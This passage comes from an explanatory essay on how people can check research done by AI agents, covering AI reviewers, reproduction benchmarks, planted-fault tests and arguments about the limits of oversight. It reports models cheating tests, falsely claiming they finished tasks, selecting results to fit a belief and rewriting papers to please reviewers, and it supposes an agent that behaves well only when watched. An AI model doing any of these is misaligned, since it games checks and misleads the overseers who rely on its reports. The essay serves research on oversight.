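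*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of AI-written papers. Six automated research systems wrote papers from specifications based on eight prize-winning machine-learning papers. Three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers that were long enough to review, and human experts then reviewed each of those 10 three times. Although the AI reviewers had accepted these papers, the experts mostly recommended rejection and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious, and the systems used models that are now very old, such as GPT-4o.

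These results fit King and Worthington's if an AI reviewer's comments are more useful than its verdict. Unlike a score of 7 out of 10, comments give the reviewers something to check. Miao and colleagues' experiment supports this, since their AI reviewer passed 86% of analyses that agents had selected to suit a belief, and 78% of a sample passed with a majority of human reviewers.

### Showing an AI the answer it is meant to check

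A team might also have an AI rerun the analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested this on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 published papers. For most tasks, the agent had to reproduce a result from the original data and code. For 10 tasks, some of the data or code was missing, and the agent had to report that it couldn't reproduce the result. Claude Code succeeded on 93.4% of all tasks.

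The paper does report the drops described earlier under a confirming prompt, from 90% to 60% for Codex and from 100% to 70% for Claude Code. But the starting figures appear to come from different conditions. Claude Code's 100% is its result with only the data and code, while Codex's 90% is its result when it also had the published paper. Putting all the conditions side by side gives a different picture:

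| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63.3% | 90% |
| All of these, and a prompt to select results that match the paper | 70% | 60% |

Claude Code did worse when it saw the published results, and the confirming prompt did not lower its performance further. Most of Codex's decline came from the prompt. Each percentage in the table is based on at most 30 attempts (10 tasks, three runs each), so the exact figures are uncertain. The tasks also tested whether an agent would admit that something was missing, which is easier to define than whether a published result is wrong.

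With little effort, the reviewers of the coding trial can give the AI the data and code but not the report, have it compute the p-value, and compare its answer with 0.02 themselves. They should also remove names and titles. On another set of reproduction tasks, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see each paper's title and authors. Without that information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, which suggests that the agents had sometimes recalled or guessed a result instead of computing it.

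### Giving the AI reviewer a test of its own

The reviewers can measure how well an AI reviewer catches errors by giving it analyses whose faults they already know. Suppose they take 40 old analyses that they understand well and plant a serious fault in 20 of them, such as ignoring that pupils share a class. The AI flags 16 of the 20 faulty analyses, so its false-pass rate for these faults is about 20%. It also flags 5 of the 20 sound analyses, a false-alarm rate of about 25%. With only 20 faulty analyses, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

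Luo and colleagues tested their AI auditor in a similar way, and it caught 78% of faulty projects when it had the logs and code. Such a test gives the team a number to use in Bayes' rule, while a preference for one review over another does not. But the team can plant only faults that someone has thought of, so an AI reviewer that catches every missing adjustment for shared classrooms may still miss a fault specific to the new estimator.

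Asking the AI reviewer for evidence with each criticism also helps. If it claims that the weighted estimator's intervals are too narrow, it can supply a short program that simulates data and counts how often the intervals contain the true value. The human reviewers then have to understand the program rather than the estimator.

### The argument that review will miss the worst errors

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are pessimistic about how far people can check AI research. They are concerned with agents that research how to make more powerful AI systems safe. They argue that such agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

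1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced AI is safe, so researchers have to make judgement calls about indirect evidence, and people make systematic mistakes in those calls.
2. Training agents to win human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers miss.
3. Agents make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers don't look for them.
4. Some of the arguments may be beyond human understanding.
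5. Agents share weights and training data, so their errors tend to coincide.
6. Researchers can't wait for experience to expose the errors, because deploying an unsafe system could be catastrophic.

The claim about approval follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 conspicuous errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes every conspicuous error but none of the subtle ones, the reviewers find 2 errors and miss 18. The work has improved, but much less than the reviewers would think if they judged by the drop from 74 errors found to 2.

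The premise is a good reason not to treat a clean review as proof of quality, but it doesn't by itself show that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research. That would also require training to create new subtle errors, which Bowkis and colleagues think is possible. Their examples of current misbehaviour are less subtle. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment is closer to what they fear. A model adjusted papers to please a reviewer, and the scores rose without new evidence, although the reviewer was an AI.

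Bowkis and colleagues imagine an unfamiliar mistake in which an agent writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test could see the file name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Most of the agents' documented faults are more ordinary, such as data leaks, selective reporting and figures copied from the wrong experiment. But this is weak evidence against the premise, because researchers mostly document faults they know how to recognise. Tests with known answers can reveal that an interval is too narrow because it contains the truth only 81% of the time, even if nobody recognises the mistake that caused it.

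There is less evidence that agents already produce arguments people can't follow. Wen and colleagues could still check the ideas they found alien, though they expected such checks to get harder. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check an argument that nobody fully understands, but safety assessments and arguments for preferring one estimator to another on messy data are not proofs.

The evidence for shared errors is stronger, though the correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores doesn't establish them, because reviewers can also agree when they have all noticed the same real fault. Wei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. In it, two methods that relied on AI judges both accepted most of the claims in which the scanning site was mixed up with the difference between patients.

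Shared errors limit how much a team gains by running more copies of an AI reviewer. Suppose one copy misses 30% of faults. If the copies' errors were independent, three copies would all miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose every copy misses the same 20% of faults, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each copy still misses 30% on its own, but three copies together miss about 20%, and a hundred copies would still miss about 20%. Using models from different companies should help if they tend to miss different faults. Reviewers can check this by planting faults and counting how often two models miss the same one.

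Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same problem across a whole body of evidence. If ten research papers each suggest that a system is safe, but all ten depend on one theory of how AI models behave, they may provide little more assurance than one paper. On a smaller scale, three simulations of the coding trial that all assume no abandoned tasks are not three independent reasons to trust the estimator.

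The last premise applies least to ordinary data analysis. If the reviewers wrongly accept the weighted estimator, a later trial may expose the mistake, and the damage in the meantime is probably limited. That is less true when someone will act on the result once and can't undo it.

### Measurable tasks as a partial escape

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people can check much research without making the kind of judgement they describe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear numerical measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its new predictions come true and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they rely almost entirely on thinking about it. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating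 the first two and thinks agents could use them to improve the tools for checking the third.

The argument for a new estimator belongs mostly to the first two. Reviewers can measure the estimator's bias and coverage without approving of the reasoning behind it, and training an AI to win approval won't make a bad interval contain the true value more often. So the reply works for a method whose purpose and conditions of use everyone has agreed on.

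Bowkis and colleagues accept that some tasks have clear criteria but argue that work that appears to have them often involves many small judgement calls. For example, Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection method had an accurate score on one benchmark, but it was wrong to judge that the benchmark represented the whole problem. In the coding trial, someone has to decide whether the simulated tasks resemble real ones and whether the method estimates the ratio the team cares about. The reviewers should spend most of their own time on those decisions, because the AI's success at the measurable part is little evidence that those decisions are right.

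### Judging the work or the process that made it

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. The reviewers evaluate the output when they simulate data to test the weighted estimator, and the process when they replay the agent to see how its choices depend on the p-value or look up how its past proposals turned out. Scalable oversight mainly helps reviewers evaluate the output. If the method is too hard to judge even with that help, they may have to rely more on what they know about the agent.

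For this to work, the agent's behaviour on tasks people can check has to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks behavioural experiments can be very informative about whether it does, as long as the agent isn't deliberately behaving well only when someone can check. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody can measure how well the behaviour carries over without some way of judging the tasks people can't check.

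In ordinary data analysis, an AI that does well on one task may not do well on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, showed almost no selection by p-value on the minimum-wage data but often reported false findings in the simulated trials. Evidence about the process from earlier tasks is therefore most useful when those tasks closely resemble the new one, with the same kind of data, prompt and freedom to choose.

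Most real evaluation mixes the two, as Carlsmith notes. An employer may trust an accountant's figures partly because they have checked a few of them and partly because they know the accountant's record. The reviewers could treat the agent the same way, but they should remember that the record of one version of the model applies only partly to the next.

### Whether reviewers have to understand the method

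People who think testing a method's behaviour is enough can point to cases where understanding adds nothing to the check. Anyone can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with arithmetic, without knowing why it works. Rubin's argument about randomised trials is similar, since a prediction made from baseline information is a valid covariate even if it comes from a black box. Reviewers also overestimate how well they understand familiar methods. Many users of a standard regression package could not derive its standard errors, and trust it because others have tested it. Holding an agent's method to a higher standard than a familiar one would lead the team to reject real improvements.

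The opposing view is that tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include, and that understanding a method helps people think of others. For example, Wen and colleagues had to look at how a method worked to discover that it chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Someone who understands that the weighted estimator favours steady tasks will ask what happens if AI helps most on those tasks, a question that may not occur to someone who has seen only the estimator's average coverage.

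In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The field consists largely of proofs, which people can in principle check without the author's help, so the committee evidently wants correct results that someone also understands.

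A similar rule for analysis plans would require whoever ran the agent to explain the method to the reviewers. A live conversation would probably be a better test than a video, because the reviewers could ask about cases the speaker hadn't prepared for. Most participants in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment repeated the AI's arguments as their own, and a fluent recording could do little more than that. The reviewers might ask what the estimator would return if AI halved the time for one hard task, then run the code to check the answer. Someone who passed this test could still be wrong about whether the method suits the data.

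How much reviewers need to understand a method depends on what they can test. In a randomised trial with an agreed estimand, they can treat the estimator as a black box if its intervals perform well under a wide range of realistic conditions. They still have to know what quantity it estimates, what information it uses and which records it leaves out. The tests are weaker in an observational study, because no shuffle or simulation can show whether an unmeasured difference between the groups explains the result. The case for the method then rests on an argument about how the data arose, and if nobody on the team can follow that argument, they have little basis for accepting the result.
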